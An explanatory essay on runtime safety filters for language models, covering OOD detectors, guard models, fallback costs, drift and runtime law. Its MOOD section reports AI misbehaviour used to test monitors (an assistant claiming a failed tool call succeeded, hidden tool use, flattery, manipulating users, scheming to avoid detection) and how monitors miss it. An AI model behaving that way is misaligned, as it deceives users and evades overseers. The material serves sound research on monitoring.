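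Ganguly and colleagues also report FPR95 for each filter. They define it as a share of the safe prompts, but their published figures appear to be the share of harmful prompts that a filter lets through when it accepts 95% of safe ones. In one test, with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the FPR95 was 4.35%. That is 2 of the 46 harmful prompts, but it can't be a share of the safe ones, because 4.35% of 250 is 10.9. The two OR-Bench figures for their own detector correspond to 133 and 151 of the 600 toxic prompts, but not to whole numbers of the 1,500 safe ones.

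The filters did poorly on harmful requests. With 5% of safe prompts blocked, Llama Guard 3 missed 36% of the HarmBench requests, PolyGuard missed 64.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service missed 96.5%. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, they missed 75%, 67% and 83%, respectively.

These results may understate how good the filters are. Ganguly and colleagues ran the tests themselves to compare the filters with their own method, and had to convert some filters' verdicts into scores. They also list the HH-RLHF dataset as a source of safe text, although they say elsewhere that its "safe" examples contain a lot of profanity. A filter that flags such an example may be applying its policy correctly, but the test counts this as a false alarm.

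### What the proof about perfect filters means

For some policies, no amount of tuning will eliminate both false alarms and missed violations. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard requires an algorithm that can check every output against the policy, and for some policies no such algorithm exists.

One direction of the proof is immediate, because an operator can use any such algorithm as the guard. For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a text w breaks the policy. They can try prompts and random seeds until the model outputs w, then run the guard on that prompt and output. The guard's verdict is correct because the guard is perfect, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

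If no algorithm can decide which outputs a policy forbids, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. A guard that blocks everything such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. These limits hold however large the guard is, even if it is itself a language model.

But infinitely many errors can be very rare. If texts use only two symbols, there are 2ⁿ texts of length n. A guard that misjudges exactly one text of each length makes infinitely many errors, yet at length 100 it misjudges only one in roughly 10³⁰. The theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, which depends on what users ask and what the model tends to write.

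The theorem also doesn't rule out a perfect filter for a chatbot with a maximum reply length, because the number of possible replies is finite and a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be enough. Nobody could write that list in practice for a policy about harm. For policies that depend on meaning or effects, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends stating a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use instead of requiring that the system never produce a certain kind of output.

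### The case for modelling only safe text

Guard models learn from examples of known harms, so Ganguly and colleagues argue that they will always lag behind new ones. Their alternative, called T3, is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that learns only from safe text. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Acceptable requests vary on the surface, but their embeddings are concentrated in one region.
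2. Harmful text lies outside that region.
3. A detector that models safe text well can therefore flag harmful text without having seen any examples of it.

If this is right, an operator does not need to collect harmful examples or predict what people will try next. Requests for recipes or help with a spreadsheet would define the acceptable region, and a new type of harmful request would fall outside it.

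The concentration in the first premise takes the form of a thin, hollow shell. In a space with many dimensions, very few points of a Gaussian cloud lie near its centre. If there are 1,024 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, a point's typical distance from the centre is √1,024, or 32, and about 90% of points lie at distances between 30.8 and 33.2. Ganguly and colleagues embedded 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for chatbots, and found that their distances from the mean closely followed this pattern.

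### How T3 measures typicality

T3 embeds each text with three different models. For each model, it uses nearest neighbours to measure how the new text fits in with the safe texts.

Let m be the number of safe reference texts and n the number of texts in the batch under test. Each reference text has a neighbourhood that extends to its k-th nearest reference text. Each test text also has a neighbourhood, which extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test texts. Let a be the number of reference neighbourhoods that contain the new text, and b the number of reference texts inside the new text's own neighbourhood. T3 then computes four features:

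- density = a / (k · m)
- precision = 1 if a is greater than 0, otherwise 0
- recall = b / m
- coverage = 1 if b is greater than 0, otherwise 0

For example, suppose embeddings are points on a line, k = 1, and the reference texts are at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each reference neighbourhood has a radius of 1. A new text at 1.4 falls inside the neighbourhoods around 1 and 2, so its density is 2/4 = 0.5 and its precision is 1. A new text at 8 falls inside none of them, so both features are 0.

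T3 represents each text with 12 numbers, four features from each of three embedding models. It splits the safe texts into two halves, computes these numbers for one half relative to the other, and fits a model to the results. The model is either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe examples. T3 treats a text as anomalous if its 12 numbers are unusual for safe text.

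A text's recall and coverage depend on the other texts in its batch. If the batch contains texts at 1.4, 8 and 8.5, the text at 8 is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, so its neighbourhood contains no reference texts and its recall is 0. Without the text at 8.5, the text at 8 is 6.6 from its nearest neighbour. Its neighbourhood then includes the reference texts at 2 and 3, so its recall rises to 0.5 and its coverage to 1.

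This could make T3 look better in experiments than it would be in use. In a test with thousands of hateful posts, each post has many others near it, so its neighbourhood stays small. A live service might receive one hateful message among hundreds of ordinary ones. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, T3 let through about 20% to 35% of the harmful texts, up from about 2% or less.

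If the test and reference texts come from the same distribution, the expected recall is k/n, so it also depends on the batch size, n. With k = 5, it is 0.025% in a batch of 20,000 but nearly 16% in a batch of 32. Unless the implementation corrects for this, a detector fitted on large batches could flag ordinary requests as unfamiliar in small ones. Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 on batches of 32 during generation, which added between 1.5% and 6% to the running time. That test measured speed, not accuracy, and used a chatbot with only 125 million parameters.

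### Strong and weak results

The table compares T3's support vector machine version with whichever guard model or commercial service has the lowest published FPR95 on each test. FPR95 here appears to be the share of harmful texts let through when 95% of safe texts pass.

| Source of harmful text | T3: AUROC | T3: FPR95 | Best other filter | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.99 | 2.0% | Perspective API | 0.92 | 51.7% |
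| Davidson (hateful and offensive tweets) | 0.99 | 3.5% | Perspective API | 0.98 | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (comments on news sites) | 0.97 | 17.2% | Perspective API | 0.97 | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.96 | 17.3% | PolyGuard | 0.87 | 66.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.81 | 58.5% | Llama Guard 3 | 0.89 | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.61 | 87.6% | PolyGuard | 0.81 | 72.7% |
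| XSTest (requests with easily confused wording) | 0.58 | 87.6% | Perspective API | 0.79 | 73.8% |

T3 did extremely well on offensive tweets, but it was only slightly better than chance on XSTest. The version with a mixture of Gaussians reached an AUROC of 0.68 on XSTest, well below the Perspective API's score. Llama Guard was clearly better than either version on HarmBench.

Ganguly and colleagues highlight a 37-fold improvement on OffensEval, from DuoGuard's 75.2% to T3's 2.0%. However, the Perspective API and PolyGuard both let through less than DuoGuard. Compared with the Perspective API, T3 is about 26 times better on OffensEval and three times better on the Davidson tweets, but slightly worse on Civil Comments.

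The result on OffensEval also depends on the embedding models. Ganguly and colleagues repeated the test with larger ones, and T3's FPR95 rose to between 28% and 41%. They correctly conclude that T3 still beats the older OOD methods, but these figures are far above 2.0%.

### Do the premises hold?

The shell of Alpaca prompts is weak evidence for the first premise. Almost any Gaussian cloud in a high-dimensional space forms a shell around its own mean, so harmful requests could form one too. The shell shows how the Alpaca prompts are spread around their centre, but not whether harmful prompts lie elsewhere. Alpaca is also a single dataset of tidy instructions, while people use public chatbots for a much wider variety of things.

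Some of the paper's own results contradict the second premise. Ganguly and colleagues tested the plain Mahalanobis distance from safe text on six sets of harmful requests. On five of them the AUROC was below 0.5, so harmful requests tended to be closer to the centre of the safe text than held-out safe requests were. On MaliciousInstruct it was 0.22, which means that the harmful request looked more typical in 78% of pairs of one harmful and one safe request. This makes sense if a short, plainly worded harmful request resembles an ordinary instruction more than a long safe conversation does, for example.

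Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts have to depart from natural language to work. That may be true of some attacks, but many harmful requests are not attacks in this sense. Someone who wants to frighten a former partner can ask for help in plain English.

T3 also failed on HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot responses labeled by which one a person preferred. The test treated preferred responses as safe and rejected ones as harmful, and no method did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the preferred responses also contain toxic language and the two responses in a pair can differ by a single word. They conclude that T3 works only when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions, and they suggest combining it with methods that reason about intent. This limitation greatly weakens the claim that a model of safe text is enough,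 because an operator can't know that every future harm will fall in a separate region.

### Detecting harm or detecting the source?

The best results may have another explanation. T3's safe examples come from collections of instructions and conversations with assistants, such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, while the harmful examples in OffensEval and the Davidson set are tweets. A detector could score highly by telling tweets from instructions and conversations, without having learned anything about harm.

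This is an inference, which Ganguly and colleagues neither raise nor rule out, but the results fit it fairly well. T3 performs very well when the harmful texts are social-media posts, and usually much worse when they are requests to an assistant, as the safe examples are. AdvBench is an exception, because its harmful texts are also requests and T3 reached an AUROC of 0.96. This could mean T3 detects some kinds of harm, or that the AdvBench requests share a recognisable style.

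A direct test would be easy to run, because OffensEval includes tweets that annotators judged inoffensive, which a harm detector should accept. If T3 flagged most of them, its 2.0% would be very weak evidence that it detects harm. The same doubt applies to its results in other languages. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harmful text has a similar signature in every language. But if the safe examples were all in English, as their summary says, T3 might rate harmless Japanese as just as unfamiliar as toxic Japanese. An operator would need to know how many ordinary Japanese requests T3 accepts.

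Fomin found strong evidence of this kind of problem in a different type of detector. He trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. In the usual test, the training and test examples come from the same datasets. He also ran a stricter test in which he trained the probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

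Leaving out whole datasets lowered the pooled AUROC, computed over all predictions together, by 8.0 to 16.5 points, depending on the language model. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.996 to 0.912. The probe therefore ranked the benign prompt as more suspicious in 8.8% of pairs of one benign and one malicious prompt, up from 0.4%.

The probes had probably learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so knowing where such a prompt came from is enough to classify it. When Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features, it was right 96.6% of the time. Single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop, because on a dataset with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was still 25 points lower when the probe hadn't trained on that dataset. Fomin tried several standard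 remedies, including giving some training examples more weight, but none closed the gap.

Fomin did not test T3, and his results don't directly apply to it because his probes were trained on malicious examples, while T3 trains only on safe ones. Every harmful dataset is therefore new to T3, but its safe test examples come from the same collections as its safe training examples. The equivalent test would be to remove Dolly from T3's training data and count how many Dolly prompts it then flags. If it flagged many, an operator could expect it to flag many harmless requests from real users, who write differently from the people who wrote Alpaca and OpenAssistant.

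### What OR-Bench adds

Ganguly and colleagues' best evidence against this objection is their experiment on OR-Bench, although they present it as a test of over-refusal. The safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, so T3 could not succeed just by telling tweets from instructions. It reached an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.931 for DuoGuard and 0.891 for Llama Guard 3. This suggests that typicality can carry some information about harm even when the prompts come from the same source.

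However, the comparison favours T3, because Ganguly and colleagues trained this version on 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench itself, whereas the guard models had no such training. The result therefore doesn't show that a detector trained on general safe text would accept these borderline prompts. The toxic prompts also come from a separate subset of the benchmark, so they could differ from the safe ones in style as well as harm.

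The experiment also does not establish that T3 reduces over-refusal as much as Ganguly and colleagues say. They base their claim of a 75% reduction on FPR95, which here seems to measure how many toxic prompts got through. If so, the two versions of T3 missed 22% and 25% of the toxic prompts when they blocked 5% of the safe ones.

Still, the experiment suggests that an operator could usefully train T3 on a few thousand acceptable requests from its own service. In Ganguly and colleagues' tests, 500 to 1,000 safe examples were enough for most of the benefit. The detector would then flag requests unusual for that service, which may include off-topic requests as well as harmful ones. The operator would also need a harm filter to catch dangerous requests in ordinary wording.

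### Combining a guard model with an OOD score

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* to find out whether monitors can catch kinds of misbehaviour that their developers did not foresee. Existing guard models are unsuitable for this test because their training data includes so many safety examples that it is hard to find a failure it doesn't cover. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out certain known failures, then tested the models on those failures.

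The benchmark, called MOOD, has seven test sets of bad behaviour. In four, the whole situation is unlike the training data: jailbreaks, insecure code, lies about failed or missing tools, and tool use that the assistant hides from the user. In the other three, the prompts resemble the training data but the assistant misbehaves in new ways: extreme flattery, attempts to control the user, and scheming to avoid detection.

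In one example, an assistant tries to add a task to a to-do list. The attempt fails, but the assistant tells the user that it worked. In the training data, the assistant's tool calls always succeed and the conversations are labelled safe, so the guard model has learned to associate tool use with safety and labels this conversation safe too. An OOD detector can flag it because the error message is unfamiliar.

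Guard models alone caught an average of 39% of the failures. Adding two OOD scores, Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, raised this to 45%. Feng and colleagues report that adding OOD detection helped more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This is a good improvement for little extra compute, but the combined monitor still missed 55% of the failures. These failures were deliberately left out of training, so the figures don't estimate how much a commercial guard model misses in ordinary use.

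The improvement may also bring more false alarms than the recall figures reflect. MOOD measures recall at a low false-positive rate on safe conversations that resemble the training data. An OOD score should produce few false alarms on these because they are familiar. Its false alarms will mostly come from unfamiliar but harmless conversations, which MOOD covers separately with 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that they no longer look unusual. That works for a language or a new product, but someone first has to review the flagged conversations and decide which are harmless.

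The three test sets with familiar prompts also limit where an operator can put the OOD filter. The user's message is not unusual when an assistant starts to flatter or control someone, so a filter like T3 that read only the request would have nothing to detect. The operator would have to score the response as well.

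## From alarm to response: thresholds, fallbacks, human review and drift

When a score crosses its threshold, the system needs a fallback, something to do instead of showing its normal output. Each false alarm puts the user through the fallback unnecessarily, so a mediocre detector can be worth running if the fallback is only a minor inconvenience, but a disruptive fallback can outweigh the benefits of even a good detector.

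Suppose a clinic in the United States uses a Spanish-to-English translator to read patients' documents. A patient who has just moved from Girona brings Catalan discharge instructions from her hospital there. One line is "Prengui la pastilla abans d'esmorzar" (take the tablet before breakfast). The translator writes "Take the tablet before lunch", because the Spanish verb that looks most like "esmorzar" is "almorzar", which usually means to have lunch. The English is fluent, but the timing is wrong, and timing matters for some medicines, such as certain thyroid tablets that patients should take on an empty stomach. The case is invented, but the error resembles the ones the real Spanish model made with Catalan.

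### What the system can do instead

| Response | At the clinic | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Show the translation with a note that it may contain errors | No delay, but the reader can't tell which line is wrong |
| Ask again | Ask the nurse, "This looks like Catalan. Is that right?" | A few seconds |
| Answer more narrowly | Show only drug names and doses that match a list | The patient loses the instructions about timing |
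| Switch model | Send the page to a translator trained on Catalan | A short delay, and the other model needs its own checks |
| Pass to a person | Send the page to a human translator | Minutes to days |
| Withhold | Show no translation | The nurse has only the Catalan original |
| Turn the feature off | Stop machine translation for everyone | Spanish-speaking patients lose it too |

Whether it is safe to withhold an output depends on what the user does next. A busy nurse who gets no translation may paste the page into a free website that has no safeguards, or ask the patient's ten-year-old to translate it.

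Filtering also affects some users more than others. In tests by Darrin and colleagues, filtering by Rényi divergence withheld 20% of familiar text and 62% of unfamiliar text. If those rates applied to Spanish and Catalan speakers respectively, and each decision were independent, 33% of Spanish speakers who sent five messages would get all five through, compared with fewer than 1% of Catalan speakers.

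The people the filter refuses most often may also have the worst fallback. *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a US Commission on Civil Rights report, which found that qualified translators and interpreters are especially hard to find for less common languages. It also cites a survey of adults with limited English who had used healthcare in the past three years, in which 30% had difficulty understanding a provider's instructions and 27% had difficulty filling a prescription or understanding how to use it. An operator should at least measure how often the system refuses speakers of each language, because an overall refusal rate can hide differences between languages.

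### When withholding is worth it

Let p be the probability that an output is bad, B the cost of showing a bad output and W the cost of withholding. If showing a good output costs nothing, the expected cost of showing is p · B, and withholding costs W either way. The system should therefore withhold when:

p · B > W, or equivalently p > W / B

In a casual chat with a cousin, a bad translation might do 1 unit of harm and a missing one 0.5. The threshold is then 50%, so the app should show any translation that is more likely good than bad. For the tablet instruction, a bad translation might do 1,000 units of harm and the wait for a human translator 20, so the threshold is 2%. Showing a translation with a 10% chance of being bad has an expected harm of 0.1 in the chat, where the app should show it, and 100 at the clinic, where the system should withhold it.

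To set the threshold, the operator decides how many needless delays would be acceptable to prevent one bad translation. If the answer is 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. Only this ratio matters, so the operator doesn't need to put a price on an injury.

The same reasoning extends to other responses. Suppose a warning costs 1 and prevents half the harm, while human review costs 20 and misses 5% of bad translations. The expected costs at the clinic are then:

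- show: 1,000p
- warn: 1 + 500p
- human review: 20 + 50p

Showing is the best choice when p is below 0.2%, warning is best from there to about 4.2%, and review is best above that. The range for warnings is wide because of the generous assumption that they prevent half the harm. If staff see the same note on every page and it prevents only a tenth of the harm, review becomes the best choice above about 2.2%.

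The rule can expose speakers of minority languages, who have the fewest alternatives, to riskier translations. If a Catalan translator takes three times as long to find as a Spanish one, W might rise from 20 to 60, and the threshold for withholding a translation would rise from 2% to 6%. Showing the riskier translations may be the better choice for each patient on the day, but the remedy is to shorten the wait, for example by paying for a telephone interpreting service that covers Catalan.

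The operator has to convert an anomaly score into a probability before using it in this rule. This means grouping past outputs by score, having people check a sample from each group, and using the share of bad outputs in each sample as an estimate of p for that group. Low thresholds require large samples. If checkers find no errors in 150 translations, the operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, because a rate of 2% would produce 150 good translations in a row only about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 translations with no errors.

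### The Catalan page meets four checks

The clinic's first check is language identification, which compares the letters and words on the page with typical patterns for each language. Catalan text is usually easy to recognise, but this page has a long legal notice in Spanish at the bottom, and several lines contain only drug names and numbers. The check labels the whole page "Spanish" and lets it through.

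The OOD filter scores each line separately. It flags six of the Catalan page's 20 lines, but not the one about the tablet, which was easy for the translator. The operator needs a rule for when to stop a whole page. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of ordinary Spanish lines, and its errors are independent, 64% of 20-line Spanish pages will contain at least one false alarm, but only 1.6% will contain four or more. A rule that stops any page with at least four flagged lines will therefore stop the Catalan page and very few Spanish ones.

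Quality estimation gives the translation "Take the tablet before lunch" a high score, even though it names the wrong meal. The rest of the sentence is right, and a model trained to score general quality may not give extra weight to that error.

The page goes to a human translator because of the six flagged lines, and the translator corrects "lunch" to "breakfast". The OOD filter didn't detect the dangerous line itself and helped only because there was Catalan elsewhere on the page. If the same instruction had been on a one-line label, the filter would probably have missed it.

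The alarm also needs to include a reason. If the page arrives in the Spanish translator's queue mislabeled as Spanish, the translator will see the mistake at once but may have to send the page back, and the patient will have to wait again.

### Adding up misses and false alarms

Suppose one check misses 20% of bad translations and another misses 30%. If an alarm from either stops the translation, a bad one gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%, of cases. But false alarms accumulate. If each check wrongly flags 5% of good translations, both pass a good one with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so together they wrongly stop 9.75%. For any number of independent checks with miss rates mᵢ and false-alarm rates fᵢ:

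combined miss rate = m₁ · m₂ · …

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) …

An operator who finds a 9.75% false-alarm rate too high could have the system act only when both checks raise an alarm. That lowers the rate to 0.25% but raises the miss rate to 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. A compromise is to use a mild response, such as a warning, when one check raises an alarm and withhold the output only when both do.

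The figure of 6% depends on independence, which is rare in practice. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) · P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the first check misses 20% of cases and the second misses 75% of those, the combined miss rate is 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%. At worst, the second check catches nothing that the first missed, and the rate stays at 20%.

Checks that share a model or training data tend to fail together because they have learned the same mistakes. Suppose the clinic's OOD filter and quality estimator both use embeddings from one multilingual network, and that network places "esmorzar" close to the Spanish word for lunch. The input then looks familiar, the translation looks faithful, and neither check raises an alarm. A check that uses the translator's probabilities has a similar weakness, since the translator can assign a high probability to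 a wrong translation. Even unrelated checks can miss the same errors if the input is hard for all of them to assess, as very short texts are.

The operator can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same set of known bad translations. If the checks were independent, about 12 out of 200 would get past both. If 30 do, the combined miss rate is 15%, and replacing one check with a very different one will probably help more than tuning either threshold. At the clinic, a good candidate would be a check that uses a list of doses and meal times to compare the source with the translation, provided the list's Catalan entries come from a dictionary and not from the same network.

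### Human review at an American clinic

For the discharge instructions, the clinic may have no choice about human review. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in US health programmes, broadly those that receive federal money, and its regulations cover machine translation. The current wording, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

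- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of someone with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions will nearly always meet at least one of these conditions. The rule took effect on 5 July 2024, according to a letter from HHS, the federal health department. A court has since vacated parts of the wider regulation, but IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes those parts as the ones that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The official online text still contained the translation clause on 20 July 2026, after HHS announced the decision.

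The regulation sets no score above which a clinic may skip the review. The clinic can use a quality estimate to choose which pages the translator sees first, but not to replace the translator. This is stricter than the cost rule, which would show a translation without review if its chance of being bad were low enough. There is good reason to be stricter, because estimates of p are least reliable for unfamiliar text, and a clinic might set B too low, since it pays for the translator while the patient suffers from the error.

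The argument against human review is that it causes delay, and the same regulation requires language help to be "accurate and timely". According to Mondaq's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations For Language Accessibility*, the department's letter of December 2024 asked for critical documents to be reviewed as soon as practicable. For text that poses no risk to patients' rights, the department appeared to accept a machine translation with a warning of possible errors. The cost rule divides text between warning and review in much the same way.

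HHS based the requirement partly on studies of medical machine translation. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* quotes the department's conclusion that every study it reviewed found error rates too high for use in health settings. Translation systems have improved since then, so the studies are weak evidence about current error rates for Spanish, though they may be a better guide to languages with little training data. The duty to review is explicit, but Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* finds that the wider legal framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI translation.

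The regulation also restricts improvised fallbacks. A clinic may rely on a child to interpret only in an emergency, and only until it finds a qualified interpreter, who must then confirm or add to what the child conveyed. It may not rely on staff whose only qualification is that they speak the language.

The threshold determines how many requests need human review, and reviewers can check only so many a day. In the earlier base-rate example, the filter withheld 2,210 of 10,000 requests a day. At three minutes each, checking them would take 110 hours, or about 14 people working full days. If only ten people are available, the backlog grows daily, and requests passed to a person wait so long that they are in effect withheld.

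Reviewers make mistakes too. A reviewer who reads the English "before lunch" first may skim the Catalan and see what they expect, especially after a hundred pages with nothing wrong. The operator can estimate how often this happens by adding pages with known errors to the queue and counting how many errors the reviewers miss, provided those pages never reach a patient.

### Detecting drift in the traffic

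One Catalan page could be a rare event or the start of a trend. To tell which, the operator compares a recent window of traffic with an older reference window, using a two-sample test. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both windows came from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the anomaly score. For every possible score s, it compares the share of requests at or below s in the two windows, and takes the largest gap:

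D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

If 90% of last month's 1,000 pages scored below 1.0 but only 82% of this month's 1,000 did, D is at least 0.08. With two windows of 1,000 pages, D would exceed about 0.061 only 5% of the time if nothing had changed, so the test flags drift.

A test at the 5% level that runs every day will raise about 18 false alarms a year. When each window holds 100,000 requests, a gap of 0.006 is enough to trigger the test, although a change that small may not matter. The operator therefore needs to set a minimum gap worth acting on. The operator also needs to compare similar periods, since weekend traffic may differ from weekday traffic every week.

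Tests on the whole stream can also miss a change that affects few people. If Catalan pages increase from one to ten in every 1,000, the largest gap in the scores changes by less than 0.01, far below the limit of 0.061. But counting pages by language shows the change immediately. If the clinic expects one Catalan page per window, ten or more would arrive by chance only about once in nine million windows.

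For embeddings, which contain hundreds of numbers, an operator can train a small classifier to tell old requests from new ones. If it is right about half the time on requests left out of training, it has found no difference. If it is right 80% of the time, the traffic has changed, and the requests it classifies most confidently are a good place to start looking for the reason.

### Finding out what has changed

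A drift alarm doesn't show why it went off, and reading thousands of flagged messages to find out takes a long time. *DEEPLENS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an early tool to help with this. Its motivating example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season by 140%, partly because people's search habits had changed.

DeepLens uses maximum softmax probability as its anomaly score, and the developer sets the threshold with a slider. The tool then groups the flagged texts by topic, shows the common words in each group, and highlights important words in individual texts. The developer can read flagged and familiar texts side by side.

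Song and colleagues had 24 programmers use both the full tool and a version without the grouping and highlighting on four language tasks. Participants found an average of 3.54 types of unfamiliar text with the full tool, compared with 1.25 with the reduced version, and their median confidence was 6 out of 7 instead of 5. This is good evidence that grouping helps people understand flagged text, but it doesn't show that the right texts were flagged. Flagging text by low softmax probability misses any input on which the model is confidently wrong, so the tool might never show the developer the Catalan line about the tablet. The participants also worked on fixed collections of text, not live traffic.

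### Late and missing labels

Tests on inputs can't show whether outputs have become worse. To find out, the operator needs labels, which are people's judgements of which outputs were good, and these may arrive days or weeks later. If human review takes three days, a fault that starts on Monday first appears in the error rate on Thursday. The operator might not learn of a wrong answer about refunds until a customer complains.

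Labels also tend to come from a biased sample. If people review only the outputs that the filter stopped, the operator never learns about the bad ones it let through. Checking a small random sample of the outputs that reached users solves this. Suppose the filter stops 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 200 of those are bad. They also check 180 (2%) of the 9,000 outputs that users saw and find three bad ones. That suggests about 150 bad outputs among the 9,000, so the filter catches roughly 200 out of 350, or 57%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only three bad outputs.

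Operators' own labelled sets are often small. JPMorgan's set of real customer queries contained 46 off-topic ones. If a filter catches half of them, sampling error alone is about 14 percentage points either way, so a moderate decline the following month would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Model updates, recalibration and rollback

An update to the main model can break its safeguards even if the new model is better. Suppose the clinic's threshold of 1.0 passed 95% of Spanish lines with the old translator. The new translator produces slightly higher scores for the same lines, so only 80% pass. False alarms have quadrupled even though nothing about the patients has changed.

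To recalibrate, the operator runs the new model on a saved set of familiar requests and sets the threshold at the score that 95% of them fall below. The operator also needs new labels to refit the mapping from scores to probabilities, because a score of 1.0 may no longer mean the same chance of a bad output. Finally, the operator has to recompute any embeddings saved from the old model, since two models' embeddings are generally not comparable.

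A company that rents its model should ask the provider for a fixed version where possible. To catch unannounced updates, it can also send the same few hundred test requests every day and look for changes in the answers.

A cautious operator first gives the new model a small share of the traffic and decides in advance what will trigger a rollback, for example a refusal rate above 8% or any serious dosing error. Rolling back means restoring the old model together with its thresholds and reference data, because nobody has tested the old model with the new thresholds.

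Rolling back a model update helps only if the update caused the problem. If quality falls soon after an update, the operator can run the old model on this week's requests. If the old model does well on them, the update probably caused the drop. If it does just as badly, the requests or the correct answers have changed, and the system needs new training data or a different fallback.

### What the law requires at runtime

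The best-known numerical thresholds in AI law concern training. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that such thresholds impose no duties on the computation a model does in use. He rates 20 ways of governing that stage and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products, but they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates.

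Laws that require a particular response at runtime mostly concern how companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, respond to users who mention suicide or self-harm. One New York law, set out in the State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect such statements and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. It took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Davis Polk's *California And New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (2025).

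California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a crisis protocol. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That figure will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean many users in distress or many false alarms, and it excludes people the detector missed.

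More such laws take effect in 2027. Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Under Washington's law, the referral can be either automated or human-mediated (Mayer Brown, 2026). Georgia's law follows on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *Georgia Joins Other States in Regulating AI Companions* (2026). A second California law, SB 1119, replaces SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors. It takes effect on 1 January, with most duties starting in July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. These include specified actions when a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm.

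China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, go further. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must generate calming content for a user in extreme distress. If the user's life appears to be in danger, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. A provider that finds a major safety risk in its service must act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service. An earlier draft required a person to take over any conversation in which the user clearly mentioned self-harm, a requirement that Carnegie Endowment (2026) called "logistically complicated."

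The cost rule suggests different thresholds for these responses. A needless hotline number does almost no harm, but calling someone's mother by mistake is a serious breach of privacy, and it could be dangerous if the user is afraid of her. If we rate the harm of missing a real emergency at 10,000, of a needless hotline number at 1 and of a needless call at 500, the thresholds are 0.01% for the number and 5% for the call. Using one threshold for both would either alarm many families needlessly or leave many people without the number.

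European law is less specific about what a chatbot must do in a crisis. The EU AI Act's transparency duties for AI that interacts directly with people have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* reports that most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems have moved to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

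The companion-chatbot laws in New York, California, Georgia and China all conditionally exempt customer-service chatbots. So if a customer tells a bank's chatbot that she has taken too many pills, these laws generally don't require the bank to have an emergency check. A clinic with a patient chatbot has less reason to assume it is exempt. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) warns that another New York law, effective on 1 January 2027, may cover healthcare chatbots not marketed as companions. Among other things, that law restricts how a chatbot may use health information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier, so the operator would have to check the age of the information as well as the content of the reply.
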